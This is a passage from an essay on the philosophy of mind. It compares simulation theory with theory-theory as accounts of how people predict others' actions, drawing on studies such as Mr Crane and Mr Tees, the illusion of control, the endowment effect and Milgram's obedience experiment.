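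Gordon calls this "hypothetico-practical" inference, by analogy with scientific method. A scientist deduces what would follow from a hypothesis and compares it with what she observes. Similarly, the observer imagines acting on the hypothesis and compares the resulting action with the one he saw. In *Simulation Theory*, Spaulding calls this retrodictive simulation, and the kind that predicts actions projective simulation. The two often work together, since the aim the player has just attributed to his opponent becomes an input when he predicts her next move.

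Usually more than one aim would explain an action, as with the stranger who speaks a foreign language to the diners. The observer can rule some out on ordinary evidence. For example, if the stranger never wants to make anyone laugh, he isn't joking. To choose among the remaining aims, Goldman thinks people attribute whatever beliefs would be natural for themselves. Under Gordon's "principle of least pretending", the observer prefers the explanation that departs least from the world as he sees it.

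In Bayesian terms, this preference serves as the prior, P(goal). Someone who predicts by simulation gives the most weight to goals he could easily have himself. Someone who took his prior from a record of what other people have wanted could give a high weight to a goal he finds bizarre. The two should therefore disagree most about people whose tastes are common but foreign to the observer.

Gordon thinks a comparison with vision favours simulation. Some researchers describe seeing as "inverse graphics", in which the visual system tries out ways of generating an image until one matches what reaches the eye. Gordon says this is analysis by synthesis, which "is not analysis by a theory of synthesis", so the inverse planner should likewise use the planning process itself. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Objects and light produce the image on the retina, so a brain that tries out images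 must use a model of how they do it. But the brain itself produces plans, so it could use either the planning process or a model of it, and we can't tell which from the case of vision.

### Is simulation cheaper?

Everyone in the debate agrees that people have a decision-making system. If they can also use it to predict others, they don't need a separate store of rules about how people decide. Gordon argues that such a store would be redundant because the observer's own decisions already conform to these rules, and will still conform to them when he decides as if he were the other person.

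The copy would also have to be large, because rules about people have so many exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone can think of days when he wouldn't be. People probably haven't stored a list of these exceptions, and may instead notice them by imagining themselves in Jimmy's situation. Gordon asks whether a runner in a hundred-metre sprint would go around a puddle on the track. He knows of no rule that settles this, so he consults his own competing desires, and his answer depends on whether the run is practice or a real race.

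Stich and Nichols reply that a fair comparison of simplicity has to include the whole mechanism. Any predictor needs information about how people decide and a way to apply it to the case at hand. Simulation theorists don't have to add the information, because the observer's own decision-making system supplies it. But they have to add mechanisms that disconnect that system from action, supply the pretend beliefs and desires, and read the output as a prediction about someone else. The observer also has to keep his own knowledge and preferences out of the process, which simulation theorists call quarantine and admit is demanding. Theory-theorists have to add the information, but almost nothing to apply it. People can also predict how physical objects will behave, which they can't do by running their decision-making offline, so they must already have some way of drawing on a stored theory. Stich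 and Nichols conclude that neither side can claim its account is simpler until someone builds working models of both.

Critics are right that the original argument for simulation included only part of the machinery it requires. But people may already have some of the rest. Anyone who can plan for a burglar he doesn't believe in can already make decisions from pretend inputs without acting on them. Simulation mostly adds quarantine, which means keeping out beliefs and desires the other person doesn't share, and the step of attributing the result to that person.

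Gordon also claims that simulation reduces how much the observer must encode for each prediction. He compares it to video compression, which records only the changes between frames because each frame is nearly the same as the one before. The observer can use a single representation of the wish to avoid puddles for both himself and the walker, and encode only the differences between them. The reduction depends on how alike they are. It would be large for two pedestrians on the same pavement, and much smaller if one of them were a toddler who wanted to splash in the puddles.

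The efficiency principle takes little memory, but an observer who uses it still has to work out which action is efficient. In chess, he can hardly do this without thinking about the position as a player would.

### Mr Crane and Mr Tees

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, asked students about two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who were booked on different flights leaving at the same time. They shared a limousine to the airport, got caught in traffic, and arrived 30 minutes after the scheduled departure. Mr Crane learned that his flight had left on time. Mr Tees learned that his had been delayed and had left five minutes earlier. Almost all the students (96%) said Mr Tees would be more upset.

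Mr Crane and Mr Tees both expected to miss their flights, and both did, Mr Crane by half an hour and Mr Tees by five minutes. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that Mr Tees is more upset because he can more easily imagine having arrived in time.

Goldman cited Kahneman and Tversky's work on mental simulation in support of his own theory. Their missed-flight example is appealing because few of the students can have learned a psychological law about missed flights, but any of them could imagine standing at the gate and notice which version felt worse.

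A theory-theorist can explain the answers just as easily. The students may know that people mind a near miss more than a clear one, and apply this to the airport. Kahneman and Tversky themselves call the answer a "stereotype" and refer to a standard "emotional script". The simulation in their explanation is one that the travellers run, about how the journey might have gone, which leaves open how the students worked out what the travellers would feel. The simulation heuristic also covers much more than minds. One of their examples is judging the likely consequences of a civil war in Saudi Arabia, where people can't use themselves as the model. Stich and Nichols therefore classify such mental models as stored information about the world, which makes them a kind of tacit theory.

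A second study in the same report is harder to explain by a stereotype. Students read that a truck had killed a Mr Jones at a junction on his way home, and wrote down how his family and friends would finish the thought "If only...". When he had taken an unusual route, about half the students changed the route in their answers. When he had taken his regular route but left work early, only about one in eight did. None of them wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner, although this was true in both versions.

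The students seem to have followed a rule of undoing whatever was out of the ordinary and leaving arbitrary details alone. They are unlikely to have learned this rule as a fact about grieving families. If they imagined undoing the accident themselves and attributed the result to the family, they would have followed the rule without knowing it. But theory-theorists hold that people know psychological rules they can't state, so this result doesn't rule out their view. Neither study compared the students' answers with the reactions of real travellers or families, so we can't tell whether the answers were right.

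### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Simulation theorists disagree about what happens between imagining a situation and ascribing a mental state to someone. Goldman describes three stages. In the airport case, a student first imagines missing the flight by five minutes and comes to feel something like Mr Tees's annoyance. She then introspects, detecting this state in herself and classifying it as being upset. Finally, she judges that Mr Tees is upset. For Goldman, only this judgement is mindreading, and the simulation is one of its causes. The student therefore needs the concept of being upset and the ability to recognise the state in herself.

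Gordon thinks the student needs neither. He distinguishes imagining *oneself* in Mr Tees's situation from imagining being *Mr Tees* in it. In the second case, the student becomes him in imagination, as an actor becomes a character, and "I" refers to Mr Tees. Gordon holds that she is then already representing his state of mind, without a further judgement.

If she does want to say what Mr Tees believes, Gordon says she can use what he calls an ascent routine, an idea he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To find out whether I believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, I ask whether Manchester *is* bigger. Similarly, the student, in the role of Mr Tees, asks whether the flight has gone and reports the answer as Mr Tees's belief. This works well for beliefs, but it's less clear what question she could ask about the airport to learn that he is upset.

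The two versions also differ about who should be good at prediction. If Goldman is right, someone who is bad at recognising his own mental states should also be bad at ascribing states to others by simulation, whereas on Gordon's view he might do it well.

Jane Heal disagrees with Goldman about what kind of claim simulation theory makes. In *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), Goldman set out to describe how people actually interpret others, which is a question for psychology. Heal says it is an a priori truth that simulation has a substantial role in psychological understanding at the personal level, which concerns what people think and do rather than the mechanisms in their brains. She limits this claim to rational thought, so it doesn't cover the effects of a drug, for example.

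Arithmetic, one of her examples, shows why someone might find this convincing. To predict what a competent friend will answer when asked for 17 times 23, one does the multiplication and gets 391, an answer that no general truth about minds contains. Likewise, an expert who predicts what other experts in his field will conclude has to think about the subject. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) identifies simulation with this use of the same processes to carry forward both a person's own thinking and the thinking he does on another's behalf.

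But perhaps the predictor is only finding out a fact. Spaulding discusses a case from the philosopher William Ramsey, in which a spectator at a baseball game sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base. The spectator infers that the pitcher has seen this too, knows that such runners are easy to put out, and wants to put this one out, so he predicts a throw to first base. The spectator looked and reasoned much as the pitcher did, but he did so in the ordinary way, to learn about the game, and then reasoned about the pitcher from a theory. The multiplication example could work the same way. The predictor works out that the answer is 391, then predicts that the other person will say so because competent people usually get the right answer. Heal's examples therefore show that a predictor often has to think about the same subject as the other person, but not that he is simulating her.

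### Resemblance and reuse

We need a definition of simulation to separate the spectator from the chess player. On the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in some significant respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lisa, who is looking at a yellow banana while someone else imagines one. The mental image resembles Lisa's experience, so it counts as a simulation of it. But Lisa's experience also resembles the image, so it would count as a simulation of the image, which is absurd. Goldman therefore adds that resembling the other state must be one of the simulating state's functions.

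Susan Hurley objected that the repaired definition still counts some theorizing as simulation. A super-reasoner who knew enough about vision could work out the picture from that knowledge. Her picture would resemble Lisa's experience, as it is supposed to, but she would have reached it in the way that theory-theorists describe. Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse, which requires the simulating state to come from a secondary use of the same kind of mechanism that produced the original. Goldman replied that someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana is reusing his visual mechanism but isn't simulating what Lisa sees.

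The encyclopedia entry's final definition requires both reuse and resemblance. Strictly requiring resemblance would be awkward for predicting actions, because a player who expects his opponent to take the pawn when she in fact defends her king has still simulated her, only badly. From here on, "simulation" therefore means reusing one's own decision-making mechanism on inputs meant to match another person's, and attributing the output to that person. Picturing the bridge doesn't count, because the picture isn't meant to match what Lisa sees.

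Heal would leave mechanisms out of the definition of simulation. She thinks that if people had a second decision-making system that followed the same principles as the first but worked only on imagined beliefs and desires, its decisions should count as simulations too. On the reuse definition, they would not count, even if the two systems always gave the same answer. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply to Heal that one system is more economical than two, and that people's real beliefs affect their imagined decisions, which would be surprising if the systems were separate.

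### Imagination and mirroring

Simulation theorists use "simulation" for two quite different kinds of process. The chess player's is high-level simulation, which is typically conscious and voluntary and can start without anything in view. Goldman thinks imagination directs it by taking control of other systems, such as those for vision or movement. The evidence for such reuse is best for vision. Some patients with brain damage who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. There is little direct evidence that people reuse the mechanism that forms their beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. Simulation theorists argue instead that evolution would more probably have reused an existing mechanism than produced another. So they rely on economy to show both that this reuse happens and that it explains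 prediction.

Perception triggers low-level simulation, or mirroring, which is typically automatic and unconscious. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Bruno Wicker and colleagues showed people videos of disgusted faces and then had them inhale foul smells. The same area, the left anterior insula, responded to both. Researchers have proposed similar mechanisms for pain and touch and, since the discovery of mirror neurons in monkeys, for action.

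An observer might use mirroring to recognize that someone is disgusted or what she is reaching for, but only if there is a facial expression or movement to observe. The chess player has to predict his opponent's choice before she starts to move, so only simulation that starts from imagined beliefs and aims can help him.

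## Whether the two accounts really differ

To predict his opponent's next move, the chess player has to look for a good move for Black, whether he simulates her or expects her to act efficiently. So perhaps the two accounts describe the same method in different words. Most philosophers who suspect this have argued that simulation is really theorizing. But one can also argue that applying the rationality principle is really simulation, because a person must first work out which action is efficient, and he may have to use his own planning to do it.

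### Pretending to be a bridge

Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation needs a theory. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on how much physics he knows. Dennett asks why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which someone who thinks that no bridge can carry more than its own weight imagines a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant. His belief is false, since a plank across a stream carries more than its own weight whenever somebody crosses it, but pretending to be a bridge won't correct it.

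Heal and Goldman replied that people are very similar to one another but not to bridges. Goldman accepts that pretending to be a bridge is "theory-driven", but he thinks a simulation of another person can be "process-driven". In a passage Davies quotes, Goldman says the observer needn't know how the process works, as long as the observer's own process resembles the other person's and starts from similar states.

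Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that an observer who simulates another person must at least assume that the person is like him. He would have to derive this assumption from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically similar, so his simulation would rest on a theory after all. One answer is that simulation may work because people are alike, whether or not the observer believes that they are. Similarly, salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows the chemistry.

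This answer is right about why simulation succeeds, but it doesn't explain how people select what to simulate. They don't normally predict what a bridge will do by imagining themselves in its place, so something must lead them to simulate some things and not others. It could be a belief about human beings, or just a habit triggered by faces and voices.

Even if it is a belief, it's a very small theory. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, reports that Davies and Tony Stone formulated it in 2001 as the "Me-You Principle": if my mental life would go a certain way in some circumstances, then, other things being equal, so will another person's. An observer couldn't predict from this alone that the friend with the dry tap will reach for the bottle, because the principle contains nothing about how people decide. He still has to find out what he would do himself. Many simulation theorists,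 including Heal and Goldman, have therefore been happy to accept it.

### When a mechanism counts as a theory

The idea of tacit knowledge poses a more serious threat to the distinction. Theory-theorists don't claim that people can state the laws of everyday psychology, so they need another test of whether someone knows them. Gareth Evans and Davies developed one for knowledge of language. Roughly, a person tacitly knows a rule if a separate component in her plays the same role in causing her conclusions that the rule would play in deriving them. Changing that component should then alter all the conclusions that depend on the rule and no others.

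The observer's own decision-making may pass this test. Suppose some component in him leads from wanting coffee, and believing that the bottle will supply the water, to a decision to reach for the bottle. A law about desires, beliefs and decisions would link the same states. When he runs the component on pretend inputs to predict his friend, he seems to be applying a tacit theory of psychology, and simulation looks like just one way of having such a theory.

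In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal illustrates the problem by imagining a man who can disconnect his own heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe what it does. When he wonders how someone else's heart will respond to three flights of stairs, the answer, 120 beats a minute, comes into his mind. The size of his heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each contribute to a whole range of such answers, as separate axioms of a theory would. Heal concludes that he has a tacit theory of hearts just because he has a heart he can consult. She thinks it's better in some ways than an ordinary tacit theory, since he can't forget part of it and it's bound to be true of hearts like his.

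But the example also shows that the two accounts still differ. As Heal notes, if the man fell ill, his judgments about other people's hearts would change. A cardiologist who used a textbook would give the same answers after her own heart attack as before it. So even if we call the man's heart a theory, he and the cardiologist will make different mistakes.

Davies tries to keep the two accounts apart by specifying what the observer imagines. If he imagines "I believe that the tap works", he is thinking about a mental state, and a mechanism that takes him from this thought to one about what he intends could well embody a law of psychology. If he imagines only that the tap works, he is thinking about the tap rather than a mental state. Heal replies that this affects only the middle of the process. The observer still starts with the thought that his friend believes the tap works and ends with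 a thought about what she will do, so the pattern connecting the two will still look like the work of a theory. Robins also thinks the collapse is real, and she extends it to every version of simulation theory, because she holds that simulation can't explain how people predict one another unless it involves ascribing mental states.

Ravenscroft argues in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* that the risk of collapse depends on which kind of reasoning the observer simulates. He sees little risk for reasoning about what is true. But if Hume's followers are right that beliefs move people to act only in combination with desires, he thinks the risk is very great for reasoning about what to do. This is uncomfortable for a simulation theorist like him, because predicting actions requires simulating that kind of reasoning.

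Davies's proposal suggests one reason for the difference. The observer can imagine a working tap instead of thinking about his friend's belief. But it's hard to say what he could imagine about the kitchen instead of thinking about her desire for coffee. If he has to imagine that he wants coffee, he is still thinking about a mental state.

Stich and Nichols distinguish the two accounts more simply. They count an account as theory-theory only if the observer keeps his information about people outside the system he uses for his own decisions. If he predicts with that same system, they count the account as simulation theory, even if the system embodies a theory. Davies points out that, oddly, theory-theorists might then have to claim that people have two copies of the same theory, one for deciding and one for predicting.

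Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on whether people use one system or two. She may be right, but the question matters for anyone who wants to know how people predict each other, because if there are two, an injury, a mood or a bad habit could affect one and not the other. Robins herself allows that simulation might still be the most plausible account of mindreading, though one that involves theory. The collapse argument, if it succeeds, changes how we should classify simulation, but it doesn't settle whether people use one system or two.

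Heal would rather ask whether an observer can think about other people's thoughts without thinking about the same subject himself. She says he can't, as with the multiplication example. She allows that he may also know some general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, but these are too general to yield particular predictions. Part of her case is that there may be no theory of thinking, or none that humans could know, that would let him derive such predictions. She doesn't try to prove this in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, and a theory-theorist can deny it.

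In *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), Stich and Nichols came to see sorting the theories into two sides as "a pointless exercise". They would rather distinguish the proposed processes and find out which ones we use. This approach seems sensible, and it applies equally well to the rationality principle.

### Who finds the efficient action?

Davies and Stone suggested a variant of the Me-You Principle, also reported by Robins, for simulation theorists who, like Heal, rely on assumptions about rationality. The variant replaces how *my* mental life would go in the circumstances with how a person's mental life *should* go. An observer who expects others to think as they should is very close to one who expects them to act efficiently, because both must work out what the other person should do.

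An observer may need only a sense of distance to predict what a circle on a screen will do. But to predict what someone will do in a kitchen, he has to plan, and he can use the same ability he uses to plan how to make his own coffee. Csibra and Gergely defend teleological reasoning, but they call simulation a natural and effective way to find the most efficient action when one human watches another. They hypothesize that simulation evolved for monitoring and anticipating the actions of one's own species. This is why they concede that the two methods are so hard to tell apart when people watch other people.

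Under the definition by reuse, an observer who uses his own planner in this way may or may not be simulating, depending on how he uses it. He might work out the easiest way to get water into the machine, which is a fact about the kitchen, and add the premise that people do what is easiest. He would then resemble the baseball spectator who studies the game and reasons about the pitcher separately, and he would not be simulating. If he instead decided what to do as if he were his friend, and expected her to do that, he would be simulating.

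The two procedures may share many steps, but they differ in whether the observer's own preferences can affect the prediction. Suppose the observer hates the taste of coffee made with mineral water. This dislike is irrelevant if he is only looking for the easiest way to fill the tank, but if he is making the decision in her place, it will influence his prediction unless he manages to exclude it.

The same question arises for inverse planning. Gordon thinks the term properly applies only when the observer runs his own planning system in reverse, which makes it a form of simulation. If the observer consults a model of planning instead, Gordon calls it "inverse plan-theorizing". When Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe the simulation reading, they refer to the planner people use in model-based reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards while using a model of the world to predict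 where actions will lead. The formula fits either reading, since a program can compute its probabilities without having any actions of its own to plan.

Gordon offers two reasons for thinking that people use one. First, he argues that observers by default treat the facts, such as the puddle in the walker's path, as shared by everyone. He calls this agent-neutral coding and says it requires simulation because the same inputs must feed the same planner. Second, he quotes a personal communication from Saxe, a leading defender of the theory-based approach, who agrees that in everyday explanations people mostly cite facts and what is good, and bring in mental states as corrections.

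But an observer could also feed his own picture of the path into a separate model of planning. Gordon objects that this would just be an extra stipulation. The stipulation isn't a strange one, though, since an observer taking the teleological stance also starts from the facts and brings in a person's beliefs only when they are wrong.

Gordon's other reason is better because it is testable. If people use the same system to plan their own actions and to interpret other people's, the two tasks should interfere when done at the same time. Watching a movement does affect the movements people are making themselves, which is called motor contagion. Gordon cites a 2011 study by Bouquet and colleagues in which the interference was markedly greater when the observed movement was directed at a visible goal.

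This suggests that acting and observing share resources, but not that those resources identify the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pierre Jacob's proposal that the observer works out the intention first and only then uses mirroring to compute the next movement. If so, we would expect interference even when the observer had worked out the goal from the action's efficiency. Motor contagion is also very different from predicting a choice, such as whether someone will sell something.

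### A mug for five dollars

To tell the methods apart, we need a choice where the observer's own decision-making regularly departs from efficiency. Suppose a man has just received a mug as a gift. It's worth 4 dollars to him, meaning he would have paid at most that much for it. Someone offers him 5. The observer, who knows all this, would also have paid 4 dollars for the mug, but if he owned it, he would refuse anything less than 7. He has never noticed this about himself, though experiments on ownership and price have found that many people do the same.

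If the observer assumes efficiency, he compares 5 dollars with a mug worth 4 and predicts a sale. If he simulates the man fully, he imagines the mug as his own, feels reluctant to part with it, and predicts a refusal. But he may imagine the mug and the money without feeling that he owns the mug. He then decides as if the mug were worth 4 dollars to him and predicts a sale, just as he would by assuming efficiency.

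We put these predictions into the formula for inverse planning, with β = 1 and all values in dollars. The last row adds an observer who uses a stored rule instead of simulating. The rule is that owners want 3 dollars more than they would have paid.

| How the observer predicts | Value he gives to keeping the mug | Probability of a sale at 5 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes efficiency | 4 | 0.73 |
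| Simulates fully | 7 | 0.12 |
| Simulates without the feeling of ownership | 4 | 0.73 |
| Applies a rule about owners | 7 | 0.12 |

So a single prediction isn't enough to tell which method an observer used. An observer who expects a sale may be assuming efficiency or simulating badly, and one who expects a refusal may be simulating well or applying a rule. A defender of the rationality principle could also say that owning the mug raised its value to 7 dollars, which would make refusing efficient. This is the problem of choosing rewards after the fact, and the example avoids it by fixing the value at 4 dollars in advance.

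All four observers think a refusal is more likely below 4 dollars and a sale is more likely above 7, so they disagree about which is more likely only for offers in between. Most everyday choices probably resemble the offers outside this range, which would explain why people can routinely predict each other without learning how they do it.

A better test would be to change something about the observer and leave the man's situation alone. Suppose the observer predicts a sale, and then we give him a mug. If he assumes efficiency, he has no reason to change his prediction, because he has learned nothing new about the man. If he now predicts a refusal, his own feeling of ownership probably affected the prediction, as we would expect if he is using his own decision-making. This isn't conclusive, since he might notice that he doesn't want to sell his mug and infer that people get attached to mugs.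 The result would be more convincing if his prediction changed before he had thought about what he would charge.

### Where the predictions diverge

The mug is one example of an agent who errs, but not every error distinguishes the two accounts. Both can allow for someone acting on a false belief. They can differ when the person goes wrong in moving from beliefs and desires to a choice, and simulation then has an advantage only if the observer would make the same mistake.

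Damage to the observer's own mental processes can also help to separate the accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder that can impair the experience of disgust. People with this impairment also have trouble recognizing disgust in faces, although they can see the faces and still know what disgust is. If stored knowledge were enough, they should be able to recognize it. They do recognize disgust from other visual cues, so experiencing disgust isn't necessary for every judgement about it. Similar evidence about decisions would have to come from people whose predictions about others had changed along with their own choices.

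The table compares two observers. The first reasons from what would be efficient, without making a decision in the other person's place, and the second reuses his own decision-making.

| Condition | Prediction from efficiency | Prediction by simulation | What could hide the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is unlike the observer, such as a robot | Works if he knows its goal and what it can do | Fails, or gives what a person would do | The robot's best action is also what a person would choose |
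| The observer can't perform the action | Works if he knows what the action costs the agent | Fails if he has nothing similar to draw on | He can imagine the action from ones he can perform |
| The agent chooses inefficiently in a regular way | Gives a better choice than the agent makes | Gives the agent's actual choice if the observer shares the tendency | He doesn't share it, or fails to reproduce it in imagination |
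| The observer doesn't know how he himself decides | Leaves out the tendencies he doesn't know about | Includes them anyway | He has tacit knowledge of a rule that describes them |
| Something interferes with the observer's own decisions | Stays the same | Changes in the same direction as his own choices | The interference disrupts all his reasoning |

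## What mistaken predictions show

A correct prediction seldom reveals how the observer made it, since good knowledge of people and a good simulation lead to the same answer. Mistakes can reveal more. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, describes an inner tube sliding down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above a pool. Many people expect the tube to keep curving through the air. Their false theory of motion misleads them all in the same direction. If they had run a toy tube down a scale model, they might have misjudged where it would land, but their errors would have fallen on both sides of the right answer.

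An observer who simulates other people uses his own mind as a model of theirs, so his predictions should have the same quirks as his own decisions. If he relies on a theory instead, he will miss any quirk the theory doesn't cover.

In 1992, Stich and Nichols used mistaken predictions to argue against simulation. They call an ability *cognitively penetrable* if a person's knowledge or ignorance of the subject matter affects how well he performs. Prediction would be cognitively penetrable if, for example, people might mispredict a decision because they had never heard of the psychological effect behind it. This should happen if people predict by using a theory. Stich and Nichols thought it couldn't happen if people predict by simulating, because a person's own decision-making works the same way whether or not he understands it.

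Nichols, Stich and colleagues argue in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* that a simulation, like the chess player's, can go wrong in only two ways: the predictor makes decisions differently from the other person, or he starts from the wrong inputs. To test simulation theory, an experimenter therefore needs a choice that people consistently mispredict, even though they would make the same choice themselves and know everything they need to imagine the situation.

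Such a result would support theory-theory only if simulation and theory-theory were the only possibilities. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, say they are, but they define theory-theory broadly enough that the observer's stored information needn't include any laws. On this definition, a rule that people act efficiently also counts as a theory. Evidence against simulation therefore doesn't show which theory people use, though the direction of their mistakes may.

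### Selling back a lottery ticket

A few days before the Super Bowl, the psychologist Ellen Langer organised a football pool at an insurance agency and sold tickets for a dollar each. She let some people choose their ticket and gave others no choice. The day before the game, she asked how much they would want to sell it back. On average, those who had chosen their ticket wanted more than four times as much as those who hadn't. Langer called this the "illusion of control" because she thought choosing a ticket makes people feel more likely to win.

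Stich and Nichols read a description of the study to undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the two groups. Paul Harris and Alvin Goldman, both simulation theorists, replied that the students had probably started from the wrong inputs. The students had heard about both conditions within a minute or two, whereas each of Langer's customers knew of only one and had owned the ticket for days. Stich and Nichols accepted the criticism.

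Nichols and colleagues then ran a more careful version. They asked 30 people to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical and rewarded them with entry in a $30 lottery. Half received a ticket and half picked one of three. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked each person how much they would sell their ticket for. The researchers also made two films of an actor going through the procedure, which differed only in how he got his ticket. Each of 77 observers watched one film and predicted the actor's price and whether he would judge each sentence grammatical.

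| Whose figures | Average price if he chose the ticket | Average price if he had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's customers | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| Ticket holders in the repeat | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Observers' predictions | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| Observers' predictions, without those above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. The observers came from the same population as the ticket holders, so their decision-making was presumably similar, and they had watched the whole procedure. The same observers correctly predicted 84% of the verdicts on the sentences. Nichols and colleagues find it quite plausible that people predict such verdicts by simulation, reading each sentence and noticing whether it sounds right to them.

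In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), Kühberger, Perner and colleagues tried to reproduce the difference between the ticket holders in four experiments and failed each time. They concluded that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995), Nichols, Stich and Leslie replied that this didn't matter, because their own ticket holders had shown the effect and the film had shown observers whatever caused it. They added that if simulation needed better information than the film provided, it would be useless in everyday life, where people predict from much less.

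This reply assumes that the ticket holders' behaviour had a cause the observers could have detected. But with only 15 people in each group, some or all of the difference could have come from who happened to be in each group, which nobody could simulate. If choosing a ticket doesn't generally raise its price, the observers made no mistake in expecting no difference.

Later evidence makes this more likely. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people who had chosen three numbers for a lottery rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people with randomly selected numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. Choice rarely made people feel likelier to win when their odds were the same. When it did, some participants already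 believed certain options were luckier, and choosing let them take those.

Langer measured selling prices rather than bets, so the customers may still have wanted more for tickets they had chosen. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that customers might have liked the football player on the ticket, or expected to regret selling it if it won. An observer should be able to imagine that regret, so if it raised the prices, the observer's failure to predict them would still be a problem for simulation theory. But it isn't clear that choosing a ticket affected its price at all, so the lottery experiment shouldn't count for much against the theory.

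### Pricing a mug before owning it

The *endowment effect* provides a better test. It is people's tendency to value an object more if they own it, as in the mug example in the previous section. In 1995, George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler studied whether people foresee this effect in themselves. They let university students examine a mug with the school's logo and asked about half of them to imagine owning it. For each of 40 amounts of money, from 25 cents to 10 dollars, these students marked whether they would keep the mug or trade it. Then all the students received a mug and made the same choices for real.

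One group of students predicted that they would trade the mug for $3.73 on average, but once they had it they wanted $5.40. Students who hadn't made a prediction wanted $6.46. Nichols and colleagues think the first group may have wanted only $5.40 because their predictions anchored their later prices.

The students were predicting their own choices, so their mistakes can't be explained by a difference between how they and someone else decide. If they were simulating, imagining that they owned the mug must not have affected them the way owning it did. Nichols and colleagues reply that if people can't imagine something as simple as receiving a mug they have just examined, it's a mystery how their predictions are right so often. But a simulation that leaves out the feeling of ownership goes wrong only for a narrow range of offers, as in the earlier example.

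Someone who starts from his own state and adjusts too little would make the students' mistake. He should also make the opposite mistake when he owns the mug and has to predict what a buyer will offer. A theory that left out the endowment effect wouldn't lead him to make this second mistake.

### Are some decisions too irrational to simulate?

Jane Heal accepts that people mispredict such choices but denies that this counts against simulation. She thinks imagined beliefs and desires lead only to further states that follow from them rationally, or at least intelligibly. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so an observer shouldn't be able to simulate the owner's extra reluctance to sell it.

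In *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols object that Heal doesn't say in advance what counts as rational enough. Nearly everyone expects Mr Tees, who narrowly missed his flight, to be more upset than Mr Crane, though Tees has no better reason to be. They also mention a well-known problem about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal trials, Stich and Nichols found that observers are quite good at predicting this error. Heal's only reason for treating these cases differently from the mug case seems to be that people predict them correctly.

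The Linda problem also suggests that people don't always expect others to reason well. An observer who assumed that people follow the rules of probability would wrongly predict that they answer correctly. He could predict their actual answer by finding it tempting himself and assuming others do too, or by knowing that people judge by stereotypes. Informal trials can't settle which method he used.

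Stich and Nichols think that Heal's proposal, without its appeal to rationality, is perhaps the most plausible account of simulation so far. On this account, imagined beliefs and desires engage only some of the mechanisms that real ones do. If simulation theorists could specify which mechanisms these are, they could predict where observers will make mistakes.

### Expecting too much reason and too much selfishness

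In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, participants believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner whenever he made a mistake. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 followed the experimenter's orders up to the strongest shock. Milgram had described the procedure to 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology and asked how many people out of 100 would go that far, and none said more than three.

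Saxe cites Milgram's experiment as one of those that challenge our "too-rosy theories of mind". She thinks adults share an oversimplified theory that people assess the facts dispassionately and reason logically. Adults therefore expect other people's behaviour to fit the standards of logic, probability and utility more closely than it does. Someone who used the rationality principle would tend to make this mistake.

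Short and Riggs give the fullest reply in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (2016). They argue that an observer's simulation often leaves out the biases that affect the other person, because the observer isn't in the same emotional state. The Yale seniors were reflecting calmly, while Milgram's participants had an authority figure pressing them to go on. Fourteen participants laughed nervously and three had uncontrollable seizures. Milgram thought the seniors' distance from the situation could explain their estimates. Some other students secretly watched the experiment and still expressed disbelief at what the participants did, but Short and Riggs answer that these students weren't under orders either.

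This explanation is plausible, but even if it's wrong, Milgram's result wouldn't distinguish the accounts well. The seniors may have assumed that people care more about not hurting a stranger than about pleasing an experimenter. An observer who assumes that people act efficiently also has to assume what their goal is, and he would make the same prediction if he made the same mistake about it.

Saxe's other example is harder for simulation theorists to explain. In 1999, Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people, separately, how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and what their spouse would answer. They expected their spouses to claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad ones. In fact, people tended to claim as much for the bad events as for the good. Students who had never met the couples expected them to be even more self-serving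 than the spouses did. Kruger and Gilovich call this expectation "naive cynicism".

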